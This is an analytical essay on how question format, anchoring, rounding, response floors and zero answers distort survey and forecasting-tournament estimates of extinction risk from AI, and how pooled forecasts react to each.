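A scale can also suggest what other people say. In a German study from 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked how much television people watched each day. When the options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16% chose more than two and a half hours. When the options started at "up to two and a half hours", 38% reported watching more than that. People seem to assume that the middle of a scale is normal and judge their own position relative to it. The middle of an extinction risk scale that runs from one in ten to one in a billion is near one in a hundred thousand, and respondents without a firm view might reasonably start there.

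### Dividing 100% among categories

The "1 in X" format seems to lower people's estimates of rare events, while asking them to divide 100% among a list of outcomes can raise those estimates.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein demonstrated the basic effect in 1978 with a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full diagram listed six kinds of fault plus "all other problems", and people gave the last category 7.8% on average. When the researchers removed three of the named faults, "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8% to absorb their share, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics showed the same pattern.

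In 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed as an explanation that people begin by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know about each one. The probability they gave an event would then depend on how many other categories the researcher listed, an effect Fox and Clemen called partition dependence. They found it in five studies. It was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading decision analysts, whose work includes eliciting probabilities, were also susceptible.

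This effect might apply to one of the largest recent surveys of AI risk, but nobody has tested whether it does. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, experts in the relevant area distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic). Catastrophic harm included, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy, so it is much broader than extinction.

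Splitting probability equally across five levels gives each level 20%. If organisations and governments took no further measures, the experts' mean probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for the centralisation of power, 16.6% for competitive dynamics and 12.8% for false information. The resemblance to 20% may reflect an equal split, but it could be a coincidence.

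A simple model gives an idea of how much the five levels could matter. Suppose that an expert's answer is a mixture of an equal share and their real belief:

$$\text{answer} = \lambda \times 20\% + (1-\lambda)\times \text{belief}$$

Here λ is the strength of the pull towards an equal split. It can't be very large for this panel as a whole. With pragmatic measures to reduce the risks, the mean probability of catastrophe from competitive dynamics was 7%, and an average belief of zero would already produce 7% if λ were 0.35. With an illustrative λ of 0.25, the average beliefs behind three of the results would be:

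| Risk and scenario | Mean answer | Implied belief |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, no further measures | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| False information, no further measures | 12.8% | 10.4% |
| Competitive dynamics, pragmatic measures | 7% | 2.7% |

A pull towards 20% would slightly lower an answer above 20%, so the hypothesis can't explain why the highest answers were so high. It matters much more for the finding that all 24 risks had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic measures, because with this λ an average belief of zero would still produce an average answer of 5%.

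The experts were not dividing their points mechanically. Their mean for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12% when they assumed pragmatic measures. The average severity of the five worst risks was about 3.5 on the scale from 1 to 5, whereas an equal split would give 3.0. Some low-level outcomes may also have deserved very little probability, because AI-related losses from some risks already exceeded $10 billion a year. The researchers found this in testing and raised their planned threshold for catastrophic losses from $10 billion to $100 billion.

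Other features of the procedure could have anchored the experts. From the second round on, they saw histograms of the panel's answers, and the form already contained their own earlier answers. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of pragmatic measures short because a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, might have anchored people. They warn that small changes in the definitions of the levels could move a risk across the 10% line. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, points out that most established frameworks for managing risk would call a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years intolerable.

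The XPT's estimates of catastrophe from AI by 2030 were far lower, at 0.01% to 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap to the tournament's stricter definition of catastrophe, which required about 800 million deaths. That explanation is plausible, but the tournament also asked for one probability at a time, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to the definition and how much to the format.

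To test the format directly, researchers could keep the definition of catastrophic harm and split "negligible" into three smaller levels for a random half of the experts. If experts report only their beliefs, they would give catastrophe the same probability on both scales. If they tend to spread probability evenly across the levels, their average for catastrophe should be lower on the seven-level scale, where an equal share is 14% instead of 20%.

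### Experts and superforecasters

The public survey alone is weak evidence about the XPT, because its respondents were neither AI experts nor practised forecasters. The institute's employee expected a smaller effect among experts and forecasters, but admitted that the organisers had spent little time on this issue when designing the tournament and that the size of the effect on the public had surprised them.

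The reader who had raised the matter gave the example of a drop of three orders of magnitude for superforecasters and four for experts. Drops of that size would change the tournament's median estimates for extinction by AI by 2100 from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters, and from 3% to about 1 in 330,000 for experts. The experts would then have been slightly less worried than the superforecasters. A format effect of this kind could therefore reverse one of the tournament's main findings, although nobody has shown that it would be so large.

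The superforecasters' answers give some reason to think that it would not. When asked for percentages, they still gave answers far below 1%, with a median of 0.0001% for 2030. They also seem to have been fairly consistent when the format stayed the same. Their median for extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.38% in the tournament and 0.225% in a separate survey, a 1.7-fold difference. But repeating a percentage question can't show what they would have answered in the "1 in X" format.

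The older experiments suggest that expertise does not fully protect against the effects of question format. Clinicians, mechanics and decision analysts were all affected by the format of questions in their own fields, and knowledge weakened partition dependence but did not eliminate it. None of these experiments involved events anywhere near as rare as one in a million, so they do not show how much format would change experts' answers about extinction.

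The XPT may also have anchored its own participants. The background material for the AI questions listed seven earlier estimates and survey results: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. Four of the seven are 5%, and a reader suggested that the experts' median was 3% because they were reluctant to move far from that number. On this account, the superforecasters gave lower estimates because they were better at resisting the anchor, or because they noticed that most of the listed estimates came from one intellectual community and were not independent.

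The list could also have lowered some answers. One participant, who put the probability of extinction by AI at 22%, thought that many others had treated the published estimates of 5% to 10% as the pessimistic extreme and had not wanted to seem more alarmed than that. The list may therefore have raised sceptics' estimates and lowered pessimists' estimates, making the panel look more united than it was.

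A simpler explanation for the resemblance between the list and the experts' answers is that the earlier estimates came from people much like the experts, and similar people may reach similar conclusions without any anchoring. According to the institute's figures, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That difference could account for part of the gap between the two groups even if neither had read the list. Showing the list to a random half of the participants would have distinguished these explanations.

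Long reflection does seem to leave people with settled views. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview in which the institute's research director described a later project with 22 people. The sceptics put the risk from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. After 50 to 100 hours of work, the participants largely understood one another's arguments but had hardly converged. A 250-fold difference that survived so much discussion probably did not come only from the wording of a question. But a sceptic can be quite sure that the risk is very small and still have no firm basis for choosing 0.1% over 0.001%.

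### Formats for small probabilities

Before the XPT, the tournament's designers warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that forecasters would need response options that let them reliably express distinctions among very small probabilities. Medical researchers had already tried to build such a format, because patients often have to think about risks below 1%.

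In 2000 Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues tested a probability scale with a magnifying glass drawn at its lower end. The main scale ran evenly from 0 to 100%, and the magnifying glass enlarged the part between 0 and 1% on a logarithmic scale, giving each factor of ten its own space. The participants were 100 veterans and their relatives and 107 university staff and students. They estimated the chances of six events on this scale, on two ordinary linear scales and in the "1 in X" format, and again about two weeks later.

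The median estimate of the chance of becoming the parent of sextuplets was about 1 in 100 on the linear scale with numbers and about 1 in 100,000 on the magnifier scale. The magnifier scale did not change answers about common events, such as catching a cold in the next year. It was about as easy to use as the linear scales, with 2% of answers missing or incorrect.

The "1 in X" format did worst on every criterion, and participants found it very difficult. A larger X means a smaller risk, which is easy to get backwards. If X must be a whole number, the format also can't express probabilities between 50% and 100%, such as 70%. The public's estimate of 1 in 30 million came from this format, and these problems weaken the case for treating it as a considered view.

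The magnifier's success was limited. To test validity, Woloshin and colleagues compared the order of each person's six answers with that person's direct ranking of the events, and found a correlation of 0.72. Dividing every small answer by a thousand would leave the order intact, so this test can't show whether 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 is the better answer. For sextuplets, 1 in 100,000 is closer to the truth, though still far too high. Extinction by AI has no known frequency to compare the answers with. The correlation between the first and second sets of answers was only 0.55, which suggests that people's answers varied a good deal even when the format stayed the same.

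Comparisons with known risks avoid some of the difficulty of handling small numbers. A person can judge whether extinction by AI is more or less likely than death by lightning without writing a very small number. But their knowledge of the lightning risk limits the accuracy of their answer, and the public survey suggests that the choice of comparisons may influence the result. Researchers using this format would have to vary the comparison risks across respondents and check whether the estimates changed.

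Another proposal, from a reader of the XPT's results on biological risks, was to ask in steps. Respondents would first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. This makes small answers as easy to give as large ones, but the orders of magnitude are still a list of categories, and people may favour the middle of it. The same reader suggested showing people what their answers imply and letting them revise. Someone who gives 1% to extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% to natural pandemics would see that they had attributed 80% of the danger to natural pandemics. For AI, a researcher could show a respondent that they had given 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in another, and ask which answer they want to keep.

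In the discussion of the XPT, the institute's employee mentioned that a project on low-probability forecasting was under way. In the September 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger still said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He thought the tournament's numbers might be too high or too low.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* also proposed training forecasters in simulated worlds, where they could practise with probabilities below 1%. These simulations could also test answer formats, because the designer knows the true chance of each event. An experiment could show which format brings forecasters' estimates closest to the truth for an event with a chance of 1 in 100,000, and whether any format helps them distinguish it from an event with a chance of 1 in 10 million. The results would show how well people put small probabilities into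 numbers when they have good grounds for an estimate. Forecasters of extinction by AI must also decide what grounds they have, which no answer format can do for them.

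## Rounding, response floors and the meaning of zero

A person who has settled on a probability must still express it in a form the survey accepts. Most people round to a convenient number, such as 5% or one in a million, and then pick the nearest available answer. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is about 0.3% might enter 0.3% on a forecasting site, 0% on a slider marked in whole percentages and "not at all likely" on a scale made of words. Recording 0% instead of 0.3% barely changes an arithmetic mean, but a single 0% reduces a geometric mean of odds to zero, even if every other forecast is high.

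### How people round

Much of the evidence on rounding comes from the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews thousands of older Americans every two years. Each wave from 2002 to 2014 included between 22 and 38 questions about the percent chance of future events, such as living to 75 or losing one's job. People could answer with any whole number from 0 to 100, but few used the scale that finely. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, Manski and Molinari (2010) proposed inferring each person's rounding habit from all of that person's answers. An answer of 50% may come from someone who rounds to the nearest percent or from someone who only answers 0, 50 or 100, and the person's other answers can help distinguish the two.

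Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, applied the idea to all seven waves. In 2014, 43% of respondents answered in multiples of 5 at their most precise, and another 33% in multiples of 10. About 5% used only 0, 50 and 100. Only 14% gave an answer from 1 to 4 or from 96 to 99, and a further 4% gave some other unrounded number. These habits were fairly stable, with about 80% of people staying in the same category or moving to a neighbouring one from one wave to the next.

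The method assigns each person one rounding habit for the middle of the scale (25% to 75%) and another for the two ends, separately for questions about health, personal finances and the economy. If a person answers four questions about their finances with 5%, 30%, 60% and 85%, the method treats them as rounding to the nearest 5 at the ends, because 5 and 85 are multiples of 5, and to the nearest 10 in the middle, because 30 and 60 are multiples of 10. It then replaces each answer with an interval, so 5% becomes 2.5% to 7.5% and 30% becomes 25% to 35%.

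Giustinelli and colleagues put a person in a more precise rounding category only if the person gave at least two precise answers. They preferred to overstate a person's rounding rather than understate it, because an interval that is too narrow may not contain the person's belief.

Depending on the subject, between 40% and 61% of respondents rounded more finely at the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only 3% to 7% did the opposite. This finer rounding is mildly encouraging for small probabilities, but the largest group of those who did it (35% to 42%) still used multiples of 5 at the ends and multiples of 10 in the middle. The table shows the sums of the published shares for the ends of the scale and the result of applying the interval rule to an answer of zero.

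| Rounding at the ends of the scale | Health | Finances | Economy | What an answer of 0% covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest 1% | 11% | 23% | 9% | 0 to 0.5% |
| Nearest 5% | 26% | 32% | 25% | 0 to 2.5% |
| Nearest 10% | 46% | 37% | 49% | 0 to 5% |
| Only 0 or 100 | 13% | 8% | 8% | No useful upper limit |
| Unknown | 4% | 1% | 9% | Unknown |

On questions about health, nearly half the respondents may have meant anything up to 5% when they answered zero. The rounding rule sets no lower limit above zero, so the belief behind such an answer could be 2% or one in a trillion.

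Members of an expert panel are probably more precise than this, since people with more education and higher scores on cognitive tests rounded less. An analyst could check by looking at a member's other answers. If a member writes 0.02% for one risk and 0% for another, the zero probably means something well below 0.02%. A zero from a member who has otherwise used only multiples of 5 may mean 2%.

### Rounding error in log-odds

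Rounding to whole percentages changes a probability by at most half a percentage point, wherever it lies on the scale. The effect on the log-odds depends heavily on where it lies. For a small rounding error δ in a probability *p*:

$$\text{change in log-odds} \approx \frac{\delta}{2.3\,p(1-p)}$$

The 2.3 converts natural logarithms to base 10. The same error is about 25 times larger in log-odds at 1% than at 50%, because *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.01 at 1% and 0.25 at 50%. The approximation is inaccurate close to zero, so the next table uses exact values to show the width, in orders of magnitude, of the range of beliefs each answer could represent.

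| Answer | Width if rounded to the nearest 1% | Width if rounded to the nearest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.48 | (not a possible answer) |
| 0% | Infinite | Infinite |

Someone who believes 0.6% but writes 1% overstates the odds by a factor of about 1.7, or 0.22 orders of magnitude. Rounding 0.4% down to 0% is an error of the same size in percentage points, but it is infinite in log-odds. If the other nine members of a ten-person panel each say 5%, rounding 0.6% up to 1% raises the geometric mean of odds from 4.1% to 4.3%, while rounding 0.4% down to 0% lowers it from 3.9% to zero. The second rounding lowers the arithmetic mean only from 4.54% to 4.50% and leaves the median at 5%.

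Giustinelli and colleagues warn of "boundary mistakes" in survey research, where people with nearly equal beliefs round in opposite directions. If two people put their chances of living past 75 at 37% and 38%, and both round to the nearest 25%, one reports 25% and the other 50%. When people round to the nearest whole percent, half a percent is a boundary of this kind. People just below it report 0% and people just above it report 1%, and those two answers are infinitely far apart on a log scale.

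A format that accepts any number removes this boundary, but people may still round very small probabilities to ones with familiar names, such as one in a thousand, one in a million or one in a billion. Someone who rounds to the nearest of these could write "one in a million" for anything from about one in 30,000 to one in 30 million. The loss of precision is serious but limited, since with nine other answers of 5%, the geometric mean of odds would be 2.4% at the top of that range and 1.2% at the bottom.

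### Response floors

Response formats differ widely in the smallest probability above zero that they can record. On a whole-percent scale, it is 1%. Surveys in poorer countries often ask people to show a probability by moving small objects onto a plate, which is easier than giving a percentage. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* describes a survey in India that gave older people ten beans, so the lowest answer above zero was 10%. Respondents were told that an empty plate meant they were sure the event would not happen. Someone who thought the chance was 3% therefore had to either claim that certainty or report 10%. *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours* used ten peanuts and let people split one in half, which lowered the smallest positive answer to 5%.

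Forecasting sites often don't allow forecasts of zero, partly because a logarithmic score would impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gave 0% to something that happened. Metaculus used to accept nothing below 1% and now accepts forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%. The new minimum is still a thousand times higher than one in a million. If nine people forecast 5% and a tenth, who believes the probability is one in a million, enters the closest forecast allowed, pooling by the geometric mean of odds gives 4.3% under the old limit, 3.4% under the new one and 1.7% with no limit.

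Lowering the response floor also makes forecasts from different years hard to compare. If many people answered 1% because it was the lowest answer allowed, some would have given lower answers once the floor dropped, and the pooled forecast would have fallen even though nobody had changed their mind about the risk.

Verbal scales also have a floor, but without a number attached. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within ten years and within fifty (Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*). The lowest option was "not at all likely", which 66% chose for ten years and 46% for fifty. Only 9% thought extinction was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% thought so for fifty.

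At least a fifth of the sample must have chosen the lowest option, "not at all likely", for ten years and a higher one for fifty. Some of them may have thought that AI could not cause extinction before 2033 but might later. Others probably thought there was a small risk in the first ten years but had no better way to express it. An earlier Rethink Priorities survey asked for a numerical probability of extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, and the median was about 15%. Respondents who choose "not at all likely" could well include people who would write 1% if asked for a percentage.

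### Answers at the floor as censored data

When an answer is at the floor, the analyst knows only that the person's belief is at or below the floor. Statisticians call such an answer censored. A laboratory reading of "not detected" is censored in the same way, because it shows only that the pollutant's concentration is below the lowest level the instrument can detect.

Censoring affects the three pools very differently. Suppose seven people forecast 2% on Metaculus and three enter the minimum of 0.1%. The table shows what each pool would be if those three people could enter the probabilities they believe.

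| What the three people believe | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.82% | 1.43% | 2% |
| One in a million | 0.10% | 1.40% | 2% |
| One in a billion | 0.013% | 1.40% | 2% |

The recorded forecasts are identical in all three cases, so the analyst cannot tell from them which geometric mean is right. Statisticians usually assume that beliefs follow some regular shape, such as a bell curve in log-odds, fit it to the answers above the floor, and use it to estimate the rest. This works well when there is good reason to expect that shape, but there is little reason to expect it for extinction, because the people at the floor may be a separate group with a different view of the whole question.

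This problem does not affect the median as long as fewer than half of the answers are at the floor. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 66% of answers to the ten-year question were at the floor, so the median answer was "not at all likely" and the median belief could have been any probability that people describe in those words.

A response floor prevents one person's answer from reducing the geometric mean to zero, and some of the very small numbers it excludes may have had little thought behind them. But the designer of the answer format chooses the floor, often for reasons unrelated to extinction. A forecaster with a careful argument for one in a million also gets the same recorded answer as one who just wanted the lowest number available.

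### What a zero can mean

An answer of zero literally means that the event is impossible. Some people who give zero for extinction from AI may mean this, for instance because they think no machine could ever kill everyone in the most remote places. But answers to more familiar questions suggest that people often say 0% or 100% when they can't be certain. In the 2014 wave of the Health and Retirement Study, 14% of those asked put their chance of living to 75 at 100%, which nobody can know. When asked for their chance of losing their job in the next year, 32% answered zero and only 3.5% gave an answer from 1% to 4%. Many of those who answered zero probably had jobs that they could lose but were very unlikely to.

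These zeros still carried information. In 2006, before the recession, 46% of workers put their chance of losing their job at zero, and by 2010 only 32% did. New people joined the survey in between, which may explain part of the drop, but a drop is what one would expect if a zero meant "my job is safe" and fewer jobs were safe. An answer of zero can therefore be good evidence that a person thinks a risk is low but poor evidence of how low. Knowing only that an estimate is low is nearly enough for an arithmetic mean, but a geometric mean depends heavily on how low it is.

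A person may also write zero because the risk seems too small to bother with. This is a judgment about what deserves attention as much as about probability, and one person may stop bothering at 1% and another at one in a million. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports both kinds of judgment among people who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Of the reasons people gave for disagreeing, 23.4% were rejections of the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of these people accepted that it posed other risks. Others argued that AI was not a threat yet, or that more imminent threats should come first. Someone with either view might well answer zero on a survey while believing the long-run risk is several percent.

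A critic who thinks nobody can sensibly put a number on extinction from AI may enter zero as a protest when required to answer. Respondents may also understate their fears to avoid seeming unhinged, or overstate them to avoid seeming naive. Elsey and Moss tested this by asking respondents what share of the population would call extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, while 9% actually said so. A few people may have been hiding their concern, but Elsey and Moss point out that respondents may simply have overestimated other people's fears.

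Scoring gives forecasters another reason to answer at the floor. Accuracy scores normally penalize overconfidence, but nobody would be left to receive the penalty after extinction. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a Metaculus user's half-joking advice to always enter the lowest probability allowed on the site's question about extinction by 2100. The user reasoned that this earns the most points if humanity survives, and that nobody will care about the score if it doesn't. The commenter thought some forecasters took such advice quite seriously.

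Some XPT participants entered exactly zero for extinction from AI. Any of these explanations could apply to them, and each calls for different treatment. If the event is impossible, the zero is right to veto the pooled forecast. A rounded zero should count as a small number, a protest as no answer, and a strategic zero as whatever the person really believes. Bates changed every 0% in his survey to 1%, which assumes that all of those respondents were rounding.

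### "Fifty-fifty" and not knowing

People sometimes give a round number without meaning it as a probability. Several surveys that asked for the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, found a surprising number of answers at exactly 50%. In two studies, *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) traced the excess to the answer format. It appeared when people could give any number and vanished when they chose from a scale with the options marked. Some people were apparently using "fifty-fifty" to mean that they had no idea.

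Rounding can also produce a surplus of 50s. Kleinjans and van Soest, in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, modelled answers to four questions from the Health and Retirement Study, allowing for refusals, rounding and answers of 50% unrelated to any belief. On three of the four questions, rounding could explain almost all of the 50s. The two findings are compatible, because many people can believe that something in their own lives has a 40% or 60% chance and round it to 50%, but ordinary rounding doesn't turn a 2% chance of dying from a particular disease into 50%. For anyone who thinks extinction from AI is a small risk, it is more like the disease, so an answer of 50% from such a person more likely means "I don't know".

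When the rest of the panel answers near 1%, a 50% answer meant as "don't know" mainly distorts the arithmetic mean, while a zero meant as "don't know" or "silly question" makes the geometric mean of odds zero.

Meaningless zeros are also harder to detect than meaningless 50s. An excess of answers at 50% stands out because few people answer 48% or 53%, and *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) proposed ways to redistribute the excess over the rest of the scale. A cluster of answers at zero looks the same whether respondents thought about the question and judged the event extremely unlikely or didn't think about it at all.

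### Follow-up questions

Asking respondents is the most direct way to find out what their round answers mean. In *Precise or imprecise probabilities?* (2022), Giustinelli and colleagues asked people for probabilities related to late-life dementia, then asked those who had rounded or approximated for a more exact number or a range. On average, the first answers were too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. People with small probabilities in mind therefore tended to round up, which seems to suggest that rounding makes pooled estimates of rare events too high.

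The effect of rounding on a geometric mean of odds depends on whether anyone rounds to zero. Rounding 2% up to 5% raises one person's odds by 0.41 orders of magnitude. If nine members of a panel do that and the tenth rounds 0.4% down to zero, the pooled forecast is still zero.

A follow-up can also ask whether the respondent's number was a real estimate. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, had 1,020 people judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and asked them whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. Asking the same question of people who answer zero on extinction from AI would identify some of the protests and guesses. People who stood by their answer could then say whether they meant that extinction was impossible or only very unlikely, and those who chose "very unlikely" could give the highest probability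 they would still have written as zero. People can probably judge that upper limit better than the exact size of a tiny risk. The analyst could use it to see whether a particular zero had replaced a belief of up to 1% or a belief below one in a million.

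## Tiny and zero answers in surveys of AI risk

The XPT accepted probabilities far below one in a million, so its data show how low forecasters go when they can enter very small numbers. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, counted the answers on extinction from AI by 2100. Of the 163 people who answered, seven gave exactly zero, and six of them were superforecasters. The lowest answer above zero was one in 100 billion, or 0.000000001%. Since the form accepted answers this small, no one had to round down to 0%, as they might on a slider that records only whole percentages.

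Grilo worked with annual risks, spreading each answer evenly over the 78 years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100. If *P* is someone's answer for the whole period, then

$$\text{annual risk} = 1-(1-P)^{1/78}$$

For a small *P*, the annual risk is nearly *P* divided by 78, so one in 100 billion becomes about 1.3 in 10 trillion a year. Grilo left out the zeros and found that the 95th percentile of annual AI risk was 489,000 times the 5th. The table converts these figures and those for three other questions back into probabilities for the whole period. The last four columns leave out zeros, and natural causes do not include diseases.

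| Extinction by 2100 from | Answers | Zeros (from superforecasters) | Lowest | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 157 | 5 (5) | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 2.2% | 49% |
| AI | 163 | 7 (6) | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 1.1 million | 1.0% | 37% |
| Nuclear war | 161 | 10 (8) | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 140,000 | 0.10% | 4.0% |
| Natural causes | 159 | 9 (6) | 1 in 670 million | 1 in 6.6 million | 0.005% | 1.0% |

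The answers on AI vary the most. Compared with the answers on nuclear war, their median is ten times as high, but their 5th percentile is about seven times lower. This is probably because nuclear weapons already exist, so a sceptic can only doubt that a war will happen and that it would kill everyone. A sceptic about AI can also doubt that a dangerous enough system will exist by 2100, and each further doubt multiplies the estimate by another small probability.

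About eight people gave answers for AI above zero but below one in 1.1 million. Including the seven who answered zero, about 15 people were at the extreme low end.

The zeros on other questions help explain the zeros on AI. Five superforecasters gave zero to extinction from any cause, and nine people gave zero to extinction from natural causes, which include asteroids and volcanoes. Large asteroids have hit the Earth before, so a trained forecaster is unlikely to think another impact is impossible. These people must have written zero to mean "negligible", and anyone who did so for asteroids probably did the same for AI.

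Grilo reads the zeros that way too, calling them unreasonable as probabilities but supposing that the forecasters meant "astronomically low". Grilo does accept very small probabilities, and puts the chance that nuclear war causes extinction in a given year at about six in a trillion, more than a million times lower than the panel's estimate under any of the usual pooling methods. A forecaster who answered zero may hardly disagree with Grilo about nuclear war.

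### Superforecasters and experts

Superforecasters gave six of the seven zeros on AI, but they also gave 88 of the 163 answers. If seven zeros were distributed at random among the 163 people, superforecasters would give at least six of them about 9% of the time. Superforecasters also gave 19 of the 24 zeros on the other three questions, but the same few people may have given many of those, so they may add little evidence of a difference between the groups.

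Dropouts could explain part of the difference. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts left the tournament early, against 19% of the superforecasters, and argued that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. On that account, some of the experts who found the subject silly left before entering a very low number, while the superforecasters, who were used to spending their spare time on odd questions, mostly stayed and entered theirs.

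The two groups' answers are also distributed differently. Half of the superforecasters gave answers between 0% and their median of 0.38%, which look close together on an ordinary percentage scale but are far apart on a log scale. The highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. On the log scale, most of the 29 AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between 0.1% and near certainty, with a median of 3% for the whole group, and two experts gave answers that were orders of magnitude lower than everyone else's. The 15 specialists in general existential risk agreed most closely, differing by only one or two orders of magnitude.

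In a group of 29, two answers that were each one ten-thousandth of the typical answer would cut the pooled odds nearly in half.

A log scale has no zero, so anyone who plots the superforecasters' answers on one has to choose an arbitrary position for the zeros. One histogram on a discussion forum put them at one in a quadrillion, four orders of magnitude below the lowest positive answer, and its author conceded that the forecasters might have given much higher or lower numbers if pressed. This placement sets the zeros apart, as if the people who gave them held a different kind of view, which the data cannot confirm. The zeros would look like the end of a continuous tail if they were plotted at one in a trillion.

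### Near dates and distant dates

Disagreement about AI is much wider for 2030 than for 2100. The AI experts' answers for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude, and even the general existential-risk experts, who were so close together on 2100, were far apart. The medians that Hadshar reports show the same thing happening between groups:

| Extinction from AI by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
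|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The tournament's organisers found that the people most worried about AI gave especially high answers for distant dates but not for near ones. The extra spread in the answers for 2030 therefore comes mostly from the lowest answers, where a geometric mean of odds is most sensitive. In a panel of 29, one answer seven orders of magnitude below the others cuts the pooled odds by a factor of 1.7, compared with 1.2 for an answer two orders of magnitude below.

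Ordinary statistics such as the standard deviation don't show differences among very small answers. The superforecasters' answers for 2030 had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, which is 26,000 times their median. Nearly all of that spread came from a few high answers, the highest of which was 21.9% in the first stage of the tournament. Replacing every answer below one in a million with one in a trillion would barely change the standard deviation.

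Near-term estimates can be very small even when the judgments behind them are ordinary. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence by 2030. Someone who thinks such a system has a 1% chance of arriving by then and, if it arrives, a one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction in the time that remains would put the risk of extinction by 2030 at one in a million. For 2100, estimates of the chance of arrival are much larger, and people differ mostly on how likely the system is to cause extinction.

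Suppose one forecaster gives dangerous AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 1% chance of causing extinction if it does, while another gives one in 10,000 for both. Their estimates of the chance of extinction by 2030 are then 0.05% and one in 100 million, which differ by a factor of 50,000. If both think dangerous AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and neither changes their estimate of the chance that it causes extinction if it arrives, their answers for 2100 differ by a factor of only 100.

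This supports treating tiny near-term answers as considered estimates, but it is also a reason to expect larger errors in them. If a forecaster is typically off by one order of magnitude on each of the two numbers, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by 1.4 orders of magnitude. The inputs can also go out of date. These forecasts come from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and a forecaster using the same reasoning now would probably start from a much higher chance of general AI by 2030.

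The superforecasters' medians imply that they expected most of the danger to come late. A risk that stayed the same every year would be about ten times as large by 2100 as by 2030. Their median for nuclear war was 74 times as large, and their median for AI was 3,800 times as large. Grilo's annual figures are useful for comparing people, but they match almost nobody's forecast for any particular year.

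The institute's later project with 22 sceptical and concerned participants suggests that timing also affects the answers. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI systems would beat humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, as Karger explains in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Their estimates of the risk by 2100 were still 250 times apart. Yet over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI. The two comparisons don't match exactly, because that set included not only extinction but also a halving of the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. Still, they show that a person can give a very low estimate for this century without thinking AI is safe.

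The general public's answers, by contrast, were about equally spread out for all three dates, perhaps because few respondents based their estimates on a view about when powerful AI would arrive.

### Powers of ten and repeated low answers

Many people who gave the smallest answers were probably choosing how many zeros to write. Grilo's data include a lowest answer, a 5th percentile and a median for each of four questions, and seven of these twelve figures are within 6% of a power of ten. If answers were spread evenly on a log scale, we would expect fewer than one to be that close. The figures may not be independent, because one person may have given the lowest answer to more than one question, but the excess is too large for that alone to explain. Several medians in Hadshar's tables are also powers of ten, including the superforecasters' 0.001% for extinction from nuclear war by 2030 and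 0.01% by 2050.

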